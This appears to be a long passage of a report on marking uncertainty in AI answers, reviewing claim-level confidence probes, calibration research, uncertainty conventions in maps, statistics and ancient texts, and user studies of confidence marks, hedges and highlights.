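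Cutting the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5% is a real improvement, but it leaves many errors unmarked. Of 1,000 claims, 186 would be wrong. Marking the 200 most uncertain claims would catch 102 of those errors and miss the other 84, and about half the marks would be on correct claims.

Some of those 84 are errors that no probe of this kind can find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss confident hallucinations that recur in every sample. The ten answers of 37.4% would get a target score of zero, so the probe would learn to mark the figure as safe. The opposite error also occurs, since 22.3% of claims with high scores were correct.

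SpanUQ also needs access to the model's activations and a new probe for each model. A company could build a probe for its own chatbot, but its customers could not. The published tests cover five open models, none with more than 30 billion parameters, and results for numbers or table cells aren't given separately.

### What models know and what people think they know

Readers usually don't see these scores and have to judge from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost this way. The paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025. In a UC Irvine statement (2025), Steyvers called the difference between what models know and what people think they know a "calibration gap".

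In the main experiment, 122 people read models' answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
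| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained a useful signal. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations raised participants' confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

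The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high. This doesn't explain people's low AUC, since people who generally guess too high can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

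The second experiment also varied the wording, so that explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but people's own answers to the questions were no more accurate. This result was simulated from existing ratings, and the models are now old. How readers respond to visible confidence scores is a separate question.

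### How further training changes calibration

A model fresh from pretraining should have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, according to the theory of Kalai and colleagues. Later training can change them without teaching the model any new facts. If training rewards the likeliest answer, it tends to sharpen the distribution, which a simple formula can imitate:

$$p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

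Suppose a model gives the digits 5, 6 and 4 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these match how often each is right. Setting the temperature *T* to 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The model is now overconfident, because 5 has a probability of 0.66 but is still right only half the time. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports an effect of this kind when models choose a number. It finds that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) both creates favorite numbers and sharpens the preference for them.

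Developers can partly reverse the sharpening by using questions with known answers to fit a temperature *T* above 1. This makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change which answer is most probable, even when that answer is wrong.

Training can also improve calibration directly. Tao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to express doubt in words that matched its chance of being right. Its calibration and discrimination both improved on several sets of questions.

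For ranges, Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using a scoring rule as the reward. For a range from *l* to *u* with a stated confidence of 1 − α, the basic version is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from the range to the truth})$$

and lower is better. At 90% confidence, each point by which the range misses costs as much as 20 points of width. If Gap's margin is 3.9%, a range of 5.4% to 6.7% scores 1.3 + 20 × 1.5, or 31.3, while a range of 3% to 8% scores only 5. A model does best on average by giving the range it actually has evidence for. They propose a logarithmic version, so that questions about billions don't outweigh questions about percentages, but they have not trained a model with it.

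*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (November 2026) describes another approach, in which the training target is the whole set of values compatible with a label. A source that gives a margin as 6% would support 5.6% and 6.3% equally, so training on it would not push the model to learn a decimal that the source never gave.

More capable models are not always better calibrated. In the forecasting test, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally gave better ranges than their predecessors. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open model with 32 billion parameters on the same 300 questions. Gemini was more accurate but had about twice the calibration error, 0.248 against 0.125.

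## How maps, statistics and instruments mark uncertain values

A confidence score helps readers only if they can see it next to the figure. Long before chatbots existed, geologists, government statisticians, editors of ancient texts and financial analysts were using small signs to mark doubtful values on pages that look uniform at first glance. Some signs show how certain a value is, and others show where it came from.

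### Four conventions in everyday use

| Field | Sign | Meaning | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geological maps | Dashed line | The boundary's position is approximate or inferred | Confidence |
| | Dotted line | Younger deposits or water hide the boundary | Mostly provenance |
| | Question mark on the line | The boundary may not exist, or may be of another kind | Confidence |
| Official statistics | e | Estimated | Provenance |
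| | p | Provisional | Provenance |
| | u | Low reliability | Confidence |
| Ancient texts | Square brackets | The letters are gone and the editor supplied them | Provenance |
| | Dot under a letter | Traces survive but could fit another letter | Confidence |
| Spreadsheets | Blue | Somebody typed the number | Provenance |
| | Black | A formula calculated the number | Provenance |

A geologist can see the boundary between two kinds of rock only where the rock is exposed, and has to infer the rest. Under the US federal standard for map symbols, a solid line means that the position is accurate, and the mapmaker can specify how accurate with a "zone of confidence", such as 25 meters on either side. The standard has separate symbols for doubt about where a boundary runs and doubt about whether it exists. A boundary that nobody disputes may be dashed because its position is approximate, while a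 precisely located one may carry question marks because the geologist isn't sure it is a fault. Both kinds of doubt can also apply to a figure that an AI gives for a company, since the number may be slightly off or the company may never have reported one.

The table's letters for official statistics come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. An "e" marks a value that was estimated rather than collected, and a "p" marks a provisional value, which the office expects to revise. Neither letter shows how large the error might be. A provisional population count may be almost exactly right, while a survey result with no letter can still have a sampling error of several percent. Eurostat also prints a colon where it has no figure, whereas language models seldom leave a cell empty.

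In 1931, scholars of inscriptions and papyri agreed on the Leiden conventions, which use brackets and dots to mark missing and unclear letters. An editor might print a damaged name as [Cae]ṣar, meaning that the first three letters are missing, the *s* is only partly legible and the last two letters are clear. How much of a letter survives can differ sharply from how certain its reading is. The bracketed letters are nearly certain in an emperor's title, although no trace of them survives. A dotted letter can be much riskier, particularly in Greek, where letters also served as numerals and a misread one can change a sum of money without making the sentence ungrammatical.

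The spreadsheet colors are a custom among bankers and analysts, and firms vary them. The colors make a model's assumptions easy to find and change, but they don't show which ones are sound. Revenue copied from audited accounts is blue, and so is a guess that sales will grow by 5%. A profit forecast calculated from both is black, although it is no more reliable than the guess.

These cases suggest that an AI answer with provenance marks would still need confidence marks, and vice versa. A provenance mark would have correctly identified Bing's 37.4% as copied, even though Bing mislabeled the figure.

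### Which signs look uncertain

Chatbots have no established signs for uncertainty, so a designer would have to choose them. An obvious approach is to look for signs that people understand without explanation. In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 72 people who studied or worked with maps to rate sets of three symbols from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical). Each set ran from "uncertain" to "certain" and varied one visual property, such as size or color.

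Fuzziness, distance from the center of the symbol, and lightness averaged above 5. Arrangement, size and transparency scored between 4 and 5. Hue, shape, orientation and color saturation scored below 4, although researchers had often recommended saturation for showing uncertainty. People accepted a fuzzier or lighter symbol as less certain, but not a sharper or darker one.

MacEachren and colleagues also tried pictures. The highest-rated ones included a smiley for the accuracy of a value and a traffic light for its trustworthiness. Pictures scored only slightly higher on average than abstract symbols, at 5.13 against 4.98. In a second experiment, 30 people compared two map regions with nine symbols each and chose the less certain one. They took about 3.8 seconds with pictures and 3.1 with abstract symbols, and were about equally accurate with both. Speed would matter in a long table, where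 a reader has to scan dozens of cells.

These participants knew that the symbols stood for uncertainty. In *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012) did not tell people this. They showed 210 people a chart, diagram or map in which some lines looked hand-drawn, and asked what those lines meant. Only 11.7% of the 180 usable responses related the lines to uncertainty. The most common interpretation, at 36.7%, was that a sketchy line stood for a different kind of relationship, and 13.9% treated it as an ordinary line.

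When another 168 people chose from a list of meanings, 22.0% chose uncertainty. Of a further 168 people shown blurred lines, 22.6% chose it. The basic list had five options, so picking at random would have given about 20%. Fuzziness had been one of the best signs in the study by MacEachren and colleagues. The two results could both hold if people easily accept blur as a sign of uncertainty once somebody has explained it, but find it hard to interpret without help. The participants also differed, with map specialists in one study and online workers in the other.

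People also linked sketchy lines to uncertainty more often in abstract diagrams such as family trees (28.6% of the time) than on maps (8.9%), where a wobbly line could be the actual shape of a road or pipe.

When Boukhelifa and colleagues told people that the lines were meant to show uncertainty, about 68% preferred dashed lines, 15% blur, 12.5% gray and 3% sketchy lines. The main reason people gave for choosing dashes was that they were easy to notice. Some thought sketchy lines looked unprofessional.

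### How many levels a reader can see

In another experiment, 160 people judged how blurred, dashed, gray or sketchy a line was, as a percentage of the strongest version. Their average error was between 12 and 17 percentage points, depending on the sign. The judgments roughly followed a power law,

$$J = \lambda D^{\alpha}$$

where *D* is the actual strength of the effect and *J* is the perceived strength. For gray, α was 0.649, so a line twice as far along the scale from black to white looked only about 1.6 times as far (2<sup>0.649</sup>). For sketchiness, α was 1.031, which is almost proportional.

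Boukhelifa and colleagues concluded that people could reliably distinguish only three or four levels of each sign, though a legend might help them tell more apart. If a program scores claims from 0 to 1, shading therefore can't show most of the detail in those scores. Readers could probably tell 0.08 from 0.81, but not 0.55 from 0.62. This may matter little when the scores are rough anyway.

### Colors that fade with uncertainty

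A map often has to show both a value and its uncertainty with a single color. One solution is a grid of colors in which hue shows the value and paleness shows the uncertainty, but readers can find so many combinations hard to distinguish. *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (Correll, Moritz and Heer, 2018) proposed using fewer colors for uncertain values.

Suppose a map shows profit margins from 0% to 8%, with four levels of uncertainty. A full grid with eight colors per level needs 32. A palette that halves the number at each level needs 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. A margin of 5.9% would then appear as follows:

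| Uncertainty | Colors available | Range that shares a color with 5.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | 5% to 6% |
| Low | 4 | 4% to 6% |
| High | 2 | 4% to 8% |
| Highest | 1 | 0% to 8% |

These palettes use fewer distinct colors as the evidence gets weaker, much as rounding drops digits, and at the highest level of uncertainty all values look the same. In a crowdsourced experiment, people gave uncertainty more weight in their decisions with these palettes than with ordinary two-way color maps. This is better evidence than ratings of how logical a symbol looks, because the experiment measured how people used the information. However, giving uncertainty more weight doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

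A later experiment, *Evaluating how Bayesian Weighting Influences Peoples' Takeaways in Map Visualizations* (2023), assigned 300 people to an ordinary shaded map, a map of "surprise" or a fading palette that combined the two. Surprise measures how far a place's data differ from a model's prediction. The fading palette did as well as or better than the ordinary map on at least some measures. It showed surprise instead of a margin of error, so the experiment tested a related design rather than directly replicating the earlier work.

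Fading uncertain values can mislead readers who take a paler color to mean a smaller amount. In one study, people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when transparency represented the level of risk. Matzen (2025) followed up on that study in *Transparent Risks Revisited* and found evidence that people interpret darker colors as meaning more. If a chatbot printed uncertain figures in pale gray, someone scanning a table of debts might mistake a large but doubtful figure for a minor one.

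### Filled gaps can look better than honest ones

Statisticians often fill gaps in a dataset with estimates, a practice called imputation. If a shop sold 100 coats in January and 130 in April, and the records for February and March are missing, a straight line between the known values gives 110 and 120. The series then looks complete, although two of its four figures are estimates.

Song and Szafir (2018), in *Where's My Data?*, ran two crowdsourced studies on how missing values affect readers of time-series charts. They varied how the missing values were filled in and how the chart displayed them. People thought the data were of higher quality when the chart highlighted the missing values, and of lower quality when it broke the visual continuity of the series. Such breaks could also bias how people interpreted the data.

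According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2022), perceived quality was highest when gaps in data were filled with a straight line, while leaving them empty lowered perceived quality, credibility and confidence. The slides report only limited evidence that the way gaps were filled made people's readings less accurate.

If the same holds for AI tables, visibly marking a filled-in value need not make the whole table look worse, and may make it look more careful. But a model that leaves a cell blank could seem less credible than one that invents a plausible number. Readers' preferences would then encourage models to guess, as do the tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Marking a value could also lead readers to trust a poor estimate, since the mark doesn't show how accurate the estimate is.

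### Pilots and a changing confidence display

Unlike printed maps, instruments can update a confidence display from moment to moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, using a decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so bad advice is dangerous.

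Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence level, updated as they flew. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

Some invented numbers show why an overall rate isn't enough. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and a pilot alone is right 60% of the time. A pilot who knows only these rates should always follow the aid. Now suppose the aid can sort its advice into two equal groups, one right 95% of the time and the other 45%. Following the confident advice and ignoring the rest gives

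$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

or 77.5% correct decisions. But if the confidence display is meaningless, so that the aid is right 70% of the time in both groups, the same strategy gives 65%, which is worse than always following the aid. A marking with no information behind it can therefore do harm even when every reader understands it.

The experiment is some of the most relevant evidence because it measured actions and their consequences. But it was small and used highly trained people with an immediate reason to pay attention. A pilot can feel when a recovery is failing, while someone who pastes a wrong margin into a report may never learn that it was wrong.

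### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Organizations that publish figures often worry that showing doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 people. In one of them, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some readers also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average ratings across the three topics, with trust on a seven-point scale.

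| | Number only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but did not reliably reduce trust in the number or its source, while the verbal caveat reduced trust in both. Pooled across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by *d* = 0.15 and a verbal caveat reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.21 with a verbal caveat.

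Marking a doubtful figure is supposed to make readers trust it less, so the loss of trust that matters is in the source. The verbal caveat may also have done worse because it was vague. The range showed that the error was at most about 5% of the number of unemployed, while "somewhat higher or lower" left readers to guess its size.

In an experiment with 1,200 people, writing the uncertainty as "±99,000" reduced trust in the number, but giving the same information as a range beside the main figure caused no detectable loss of trust. The word "estimated" had no effect, even on how uncertain the figure seemed, and "around" did no better in the next experiment. If "estimated" has no effect in a sentence, a small "e" for "estimated" in a table may well have no effect on most readers either.

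Van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some people and doubled it for others, and found no reliable difference in how uncertain the number seemed (*p* = 0.055). People evidently noticed the range but couldn't judge whether it was wide. This is a problem for chatbots, whose ranges tend to be too narrow, because a range that is too narrow might make a number seem about as uncertain as an accurate range would.

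In a preregistered experiment on migration with 1,050 people, those with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. The last experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain and had no detectable effect on trust. These readers had volunteered for the survey, and about three-quarters were men.

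In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source. These findings agree well with the earlier results.

Average reactions to stated uncertainty can hide people who react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Even so, the objection that showing uncertainty reduces trust looks weak for a range around a stated figure. It is stronger for vague caveats, which chatbots can easily produce.

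All of this concerns official reports and news articles, where readers may have assumed that a statistician calculated the range. They may trust a chatbot's range less, or trust it too much if it has no basis.

### Three conditions for a working code

**The producer has to know which values are doubtful.** A geologist knows which stretches of a boundary were visible, an editor of an inscription knows which letters were legible, and a statistician knows which returns are missing. They learn this while doing the work, before the results are drawn or printed. A language model has no comparable record for a figure it generates, and current confidence scores miss many errors. Software that copies or calculates a figure outside the model can keep such a record, so it may be easier to report where those figures came from than how reliable they are.

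**Readers have to know what a convention for marking uncertainty means.** Geologists, bankers and classicists learn their conventions in training, and maps usually have a legend as well. Most people who saw a sketchy line without an explanation didn't think of uncertainty. An AI company would have to teach its convention to the general public, which would be harder if every chatbot used a different one. Plain words don't need a legend, but readers can overlook even a familiar word like "estimated".

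**The producer has to apply the code every time.** A solid line on a map is informative because the geologist would otherwise have dashed it. Once a page has some marks, readers have reason to treat everything else as sound. Suppose a share *q* of the figures in an answer are doubtful, and a system marks a share *c* of those and never marks a sound one. The chance that an unmarked figure is doubtful is then

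$$P(\text{doubtful} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}$$

If 20% of the figures are doubtful and the system marks half of the doubtful ones, an unmarked figure has an 11% chance of being doubtful. That is lower than 20%, but a reader who takes unmarked figures as verified will treat the risk as zero. If the system marks 90% of the doubtful figures, the chance falls to about 2%, and the reader's assumption does much less harm.

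People also break color codes in small ways. A banker who writes a formula such as "=B4\*1.05" has put a typed guess inside a cell whose black color marks it as a formula. Spreadsheet software can list every cell that contains a typed number, so a colleague can check most of the colors. Checking a confidence mark is harder, because someone has to find out whether the figure is right.

Marks of uncertainty get lost when somebody copies a value without them. A Eurostat figure can lose the "p" that marks it as provisional when somebody copies it into a chart, and a quotation from an inscription can lose the square brackets around words that an editor supplied. Scholars can also overlook marks that are still on the page. In 1989, the historian Ernst Badian criticized "history from square brackets", in which scholars build arguments on an editor's words even though they can see the brackets and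 know what they mean.

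## What happens when AI answers mark their own uncertainty

Coloring the doubtful figures looks like an obvious remedy for uniform formatting. Researchers have tried this, or something close to it, in about a dozen trials, and the results are less encouraging than the idea. The case for marking rests on four premises:

1. The score behind a mark separates right figures from wrong ones.
2. Readers understand the mark.
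3. Readers check the marked figures and don't trust the rest more.
4. Their checks succeed.

Weakness in one premise can cancel strength in another. Suppose software marks a share *c* of the wrong figures, readers check a share *m* of marked figures and *n* of unmarked ones, and a share *s* of their checks on wrong figures reveal the error. Readers then catch this share of the errors:

$$s\,[\,c\,m + (1-c)\,n\,]$$

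SpanUQ, the probe that scores individual claims, flags about 55% of errors if it marks the most uncertain fifth of claims. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. If readers check 30% of claims when nothing is marked, and 80% of checks succeed, they catch 24% of errors. If marks lead them to check 70% of marked claims and still 30% of the rest, they catch 42%. If they stop checking unmarked claims, they catch 31%. If they also check only half of the marked claims, they catch 22%, which is less than with no marks.

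### Marks that point at the wrong thing

Early work on code showed that the effect of highlighting uncertain parts depends heavily on the score used to choose them. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers ten minutes each to correct three short programs written by Codex, an older OpenAI model. One program had no highlights, another highlighted the tokens with the lowest probability, and the third highlighted the tokens that other programmers were most likely to edit.

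| | No marks | Low probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged without marks | | 76.8% | 53.5% |

In one program, a line had 1 where it needed −1. The edit score highlighted that line, while the probability score, which marks improbable tokens, highlighted a function name because the model could have chosen many others. The probability highlights hardly changed what the programmers did. Programmers worked faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights, but none of the differences in tests passed was statistically significant.

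The edit score had an advantage that no chatbot has. It came from nine programmers who had already corrected the same programs.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues reported a better result for ordinary searches. People who used an AI search tool to research and compare products relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, some participants saw colors that showed how confident the tool was, and they noticed wrong information much more often and made better decisions. This is the most favorable trial of color marks, and product facts are more like the figures in a financial table than code is, because each is a separate fact that a reader can look up.

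Most of the later trials used unrealistic scores. In some, the marks were unrelated to whether the answer was right, and in others they were always accurate. Both designs help show which premise fails. If readers do badly even with perfect marks, inaccurate marks can't be the cause.

### What people think confidence means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about chatbots that display their confidence. Everyone wanted such a display, but they disagreed about its meaning. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

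A reader could take a table of ten figures labeled "85% confident" to mean that all ten are probably right, that one or two are probably wrong, or that somebody has already checked them.

Even marking text as high-confidence can reduce readers' trust. In the experiment on Google's AI Overviews, Li and Aral also highlighted text to show the AI's confidence. The highlighting reduced trust whether the confidence shown was high or low, perhaps because any mention of confidence reminds readers that the answer could be wrong.

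Warren and colleagues then ran the largest trial so far, with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg for a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots also showed high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

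Signs of high confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and so did being correct. The signs had a real but small effect, even though a reader who took a stated confidence of "30%" literally should have expected the answer to be wrong.

The trial also compared formats, including words, percentages, chat bubbles and source icons. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a simple high or low label than with a percentage (*d* = 0.13). These comparisons provide little evidence about whether confidence marks work, because they average high and low confidence together and opposite effects would partly cancel out.

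The differences between formats disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This doesn't count much against confidence marks, which are meant to guide people who don't yet know the answer. The confidence level still had an effect. Trust fell more after a high-confidence answer than after a low-confidence one (by 0.57 points against 0.41, averaged over right and wrong answers), so a developer who overstates confidence may lose trust later. The participants only rated a screenshot, so the trial didn't measure whether marks make people check answers.

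### Hedges, shaded words and reasoning steps

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedged wording with 404 people. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI that was wrong on four of the eight. Some participants saw a personal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", at the start of half the AI's answers, and others saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The hedges were as common on right answers as on wrong ones.

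| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4%, by coincidence | 74.2% |

Personal hedges significantly improved accuracy, even though they did not indicate which answers were wrong. People also reported searching the internet more often after a hedged answer (34.1%) than after an unhedged one from the same AI (23.0%).

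Random hedges could help here because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason for doubt was useful. In the group with personal hedges, a hedge reduced people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If *q* is the share of wrong answers, the net effect is

$$8.4\,q - 3.0\,(1-q)$$

which is positive only when more than about 26% of the answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the corresponding threshold is about 43%. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, random personal hedges would *reduce* accuracy by about 2.4 points, assuming people reacted in the same way. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, so the thresholds are rough.

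*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar test to compare uncertainty marks that cover different amounts of text. The study gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities.

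| | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, agreement was 88.6% with shading and 82.7% without. When it was wrong, agreement was 57.3% with shading and 51.7% without. Because the two increases were almost the same size and half the answers were wrong, accuracy stayed about the same. The study tested many outcomes, and the effect on agreement only just reached significance, so it needs replication.

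People who saw the reasoning diagram checked less, but part of that drop may have been sensible. They searched the web for 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. On the wrong answers, they searched about as often as people without marks did overall. They may have avoided some unnecessary searches, but they didn't answer more accurately.

Of the people who saw answers without uncertainty marks, a third searched the web and more than half clicked a link, so many were already skeptical. All had used AI before, nearly all had a degree, and the screen displayed the search tools prominently. Marks might do more for people who rarely check answers.

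### Helping readers choose what to check

A long answer can have more doubtful claims than anyone has time to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built U-Lens for this problem. The system ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains what could be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two AI answers, one with U-Lens and one with a low, medium or high support label on every sentence. They had five checks for each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. They wasted an average of 1.75 checks on error-free material with the labels, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported a lower workload.

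Both versions used scores from the same program, so much of the gain probably came from how U-Lens presented them. U-Lens could mark a single date or place within a sentence. With the labels, people had to guess what was wrong, and one participant asked, "what exactly are you questioning?"

The trial doesn't show that U-Lens is better than an unmarked answer, because nobody in it reviewed one. The researchers also chose answers with a reasonable number of errors. In a nearly flawless answer, most of the top-ranked items would be false alarms.

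### When unmarked text looks verified

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named the main danger of marking only some items. They studied warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can't check every headline, so some false ones carry no warning, and readers may conclude that those have been verified.

In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some headlines made those headlines seem less accurate, but it made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

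| | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels on any headline | | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus "true" labels on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Adding "true" labels removed the effect, presumably because a headline with no label no longer looked like one that had passed a check.

Readers can reasonably trust unmarked items somewhat more, because a useful uncertainty score leaves fewer errors among them. But with SpanUQ, about one unmarked claim in ten would still be wrong. Those errors may also be the hardest to notice, since SpanUQ's developers warn that it misses confident hallucinations.

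Users of U-Lens described this risk. One said "there is no way I would verify that sentence" about an unmarked sentence that contained a factual error. Another admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. A third instead spent extra time looking for problems the system might have missed. But 13 of the 18 users said U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would otherwise have assumed were right.

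The measured evidence from AI answers is weaker than these comments suggest. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens alone when the edit highlights were on, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no marks. The 79.3% includes the tokens that most needed editing, so the gap doesn't establish an implied truth effect. The paper's other averages imply that programmers who saw no marks also left alone about 87% of the tokens that the highlights would have left unmarked, so the highlights seem to have made no difference to the rest of the code.

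In the trial of hedges, personal hedges may have made people doubt unhedged answers too. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people who had seen personal hedges on other questions answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The figure for people who had seen impersonal hedges was 32.8%, so there was neither a similar benefit nor an implied truth effect.

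An implied truth effect could explain why agreement rose when words were shaded. If most words in a medical answer are white and a few are red, the white ones may look approved. But Villavicencio and colleagues measured agreement with the whole answer, not belief in the unshaded words, so this explanation remains a guess.

One response is to mark everything, as the "true" labels did for headlines, for example with green on sound figures and red on doubtful ones. But a green mark on a wrong figure gives stronger false assurance than no mark. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when a model highlighted the facts in a question that supported its answer. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers, but also tended to make them accept wrong ones.

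### Whether the checks succeed

A reader who rightly doubts a figure still has to find the correct one. On the medical questions that the AI got wrong in the trial by Kim and colleagues, people without AI were right only 64.7% of the time, though nearly all of them used the internet. People who saw the AI's wrong answer with a personal hedge were right 52.0% of the time.

One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues said they had carefully checked the answers by web search and were very confident in the results, but they got only half of the questions right. In the U-Lens trial, people checked facts about biographies, historical events and science, often on Wikipedia. They still judged only 72.5% of their chosen items correctly, and 62.5% with the simpler labels. The difference was not significant in this group of 18 people.

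Checking worked best for programmers, because they could run tests on their code. On two of the three programs, everyone who finished within ten minutes passed every test. But some relied too heavily on them. On one program, editing only the highlighted tokens was enough to pass the tests, but the code still mishandled an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who worked on it with edit highlights made this mistake, about the same proportion as in the other groups. They submitted their code sooner.

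A reader who has a company's report can check its operating margin more easily than the answer to a medical question. But searching the report for the number alone would not reveal that a figure was mislabeled, as Bing's 37.4% was.

### Removing doubtful content or making it vague

A system could hide doubtful content from readers instead of highlighting it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared the two approaches with 148 IBM employees, who read short biographies by ChatGPT in which 43% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange, and another saw the right ones highlighted in blue. A third group saw the wrong facts replaced with "[..]", and a fourth saw vaguer versions of them, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Everyone then judged whether statements about each person were correct, and could follow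 a link to Wikipedia.

| | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.22 | 58% | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 37% | 66% |
| Right facts highlighted | 3.31 | 60% | 78% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 59% | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 56% | 90% |

Removal and vagueness led to significantly more correct judgments than highlighting the wrong facts did, but neither was significantly better than no marks. The drop from 78% to 66% with orange highlights wasn't significant, and neither was the drop in visits to Wikipedia.

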